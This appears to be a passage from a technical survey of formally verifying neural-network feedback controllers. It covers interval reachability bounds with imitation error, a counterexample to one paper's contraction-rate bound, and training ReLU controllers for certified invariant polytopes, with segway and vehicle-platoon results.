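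Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, train a network to imitate the filter and compute boxes for the system with this network. They then enlarge each box by a ball that accounts for the imitation error. Let $M$ be the largest difference between the two controllers, $\ell$ the plant's sensitivity to the control, and $c$ a bound on the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. For constant $c\ne0$, their bound on the distance between the two systems at time $t$ becomes

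$$\frac{\ell M}{c}\bigl(e^{ct}-1\bigr).$$

With a negative $c$ this never exceeds $\ell M/|c|$, while with a positive $c$ it grows exponentially.

The paper computes $c$ from the slope matrix of the network's affine bounds, which is not safe in general because these bounds limit the network's values but not its local slope. Take $\dot x=-x+u$ with $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. On $[-1,1]$ the parallel lines have slope $\tfrac12$, which gives $c=-\tfrac12$ and a distance of at most $0.787M$ at $t=1$. But for positive $x$ the two terms cancel and $\dot x=0$, so a constant control error of $M$ shifts the state by $M$ by $t=1$. Bounds on the network's Jacobian would give a valid $c$. The constant $M$ also needs a proof over the whole region, because an error measured on test points may miss the worst case.

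### Training for an invariant set

One can train the network until the test succeeds instead of testing a finished controller. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) does this for polytopes, sets of the form $\underline y\le Hx\le\overline y$, where $H$ may have more rows than the system has state variables. The vector $y=Hx$ is then the state of a lifted system with redundant coordinates, in which the polytope becomes a box.

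For example, in the mechanical system with $u=-2x_1-3x_2$, let $y_1=x_1$, $y_2=x_2$ and $y_3=x_1+x_2$, with all three between $-1$ and $1$. On the face $y_1=1$, the redundant coordinate gives $y_2=y_3-1\le0$, so the position cannot increase there. Without $y_3$, the velocity could be as high as 1 on this face. On $y_2=1$, the bounds on $y_1$ and $y_3$ give $-1\le y_1\le0$, so $\dot y_2\le2-3=-1$. On $y_3=1$, the true rate is $\dot y_3=-2(x_1+x_2)=-2$. The opposite faces follow by symmetry, so the polytope is invariant.

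The lifted system must express $x$ in terms of $y$, which can be done in many ways when the coordinates are redundant. The standard pseudoinverse gives $x_1+x_2=\tfrac13(y_1+y_2+2y_3)$. Interval arithmetic then bounds $\dot y_3$ on the last face by $-\tfrac43$, whereas using $x_1+x_2=y_3$ gives the exact value $-2$. Every choice is correct when $y$ comes from an actual state $x$, so the training program can search for one that gives tight bounds, much as α-CROWN searches for the slopes of its lower bounds.

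The training loss adds a penalty for every face that fails the test:

$$\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon-\dot{\underline y}_i)+\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon+\dot{\overline y}_i),$$

where $\dot{\underline y}_i$ and $\dot{\overline y}_i$ are the embedding system's velocities and $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. The penalty is zero once all faces pass with that margin. The program adjusts the network's weights and the choice of inverse together and stops when the test succeeds.

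On a segway model with three state variables and an uncertainty of 2 percent in each of eleven parameters, this took 150 seconds, including 139 to compile the code. FI-ODE, an earlier method that checks many sampled points along the boundary, took 2,758 seconds. But its invariant set had a volume of 0.158, about 100 times the new method's 0.00152. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's set is larger because its shape can change during training, while their polytope is fixed. They had to divide the disturbances into $2^{11}=2048$ cases, a number that doubles with each additional uncertain parameter.

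The method scales much better with the number of state variables. For platoons of vehicles that share one ReLU network, setup and training took 43 seconds with 8 state variables and about 25 minutes with 56. These controllers were trained only to keep the platoon inside the polytope, so the experiment does not measure how much the guarantee reduces driving performance.
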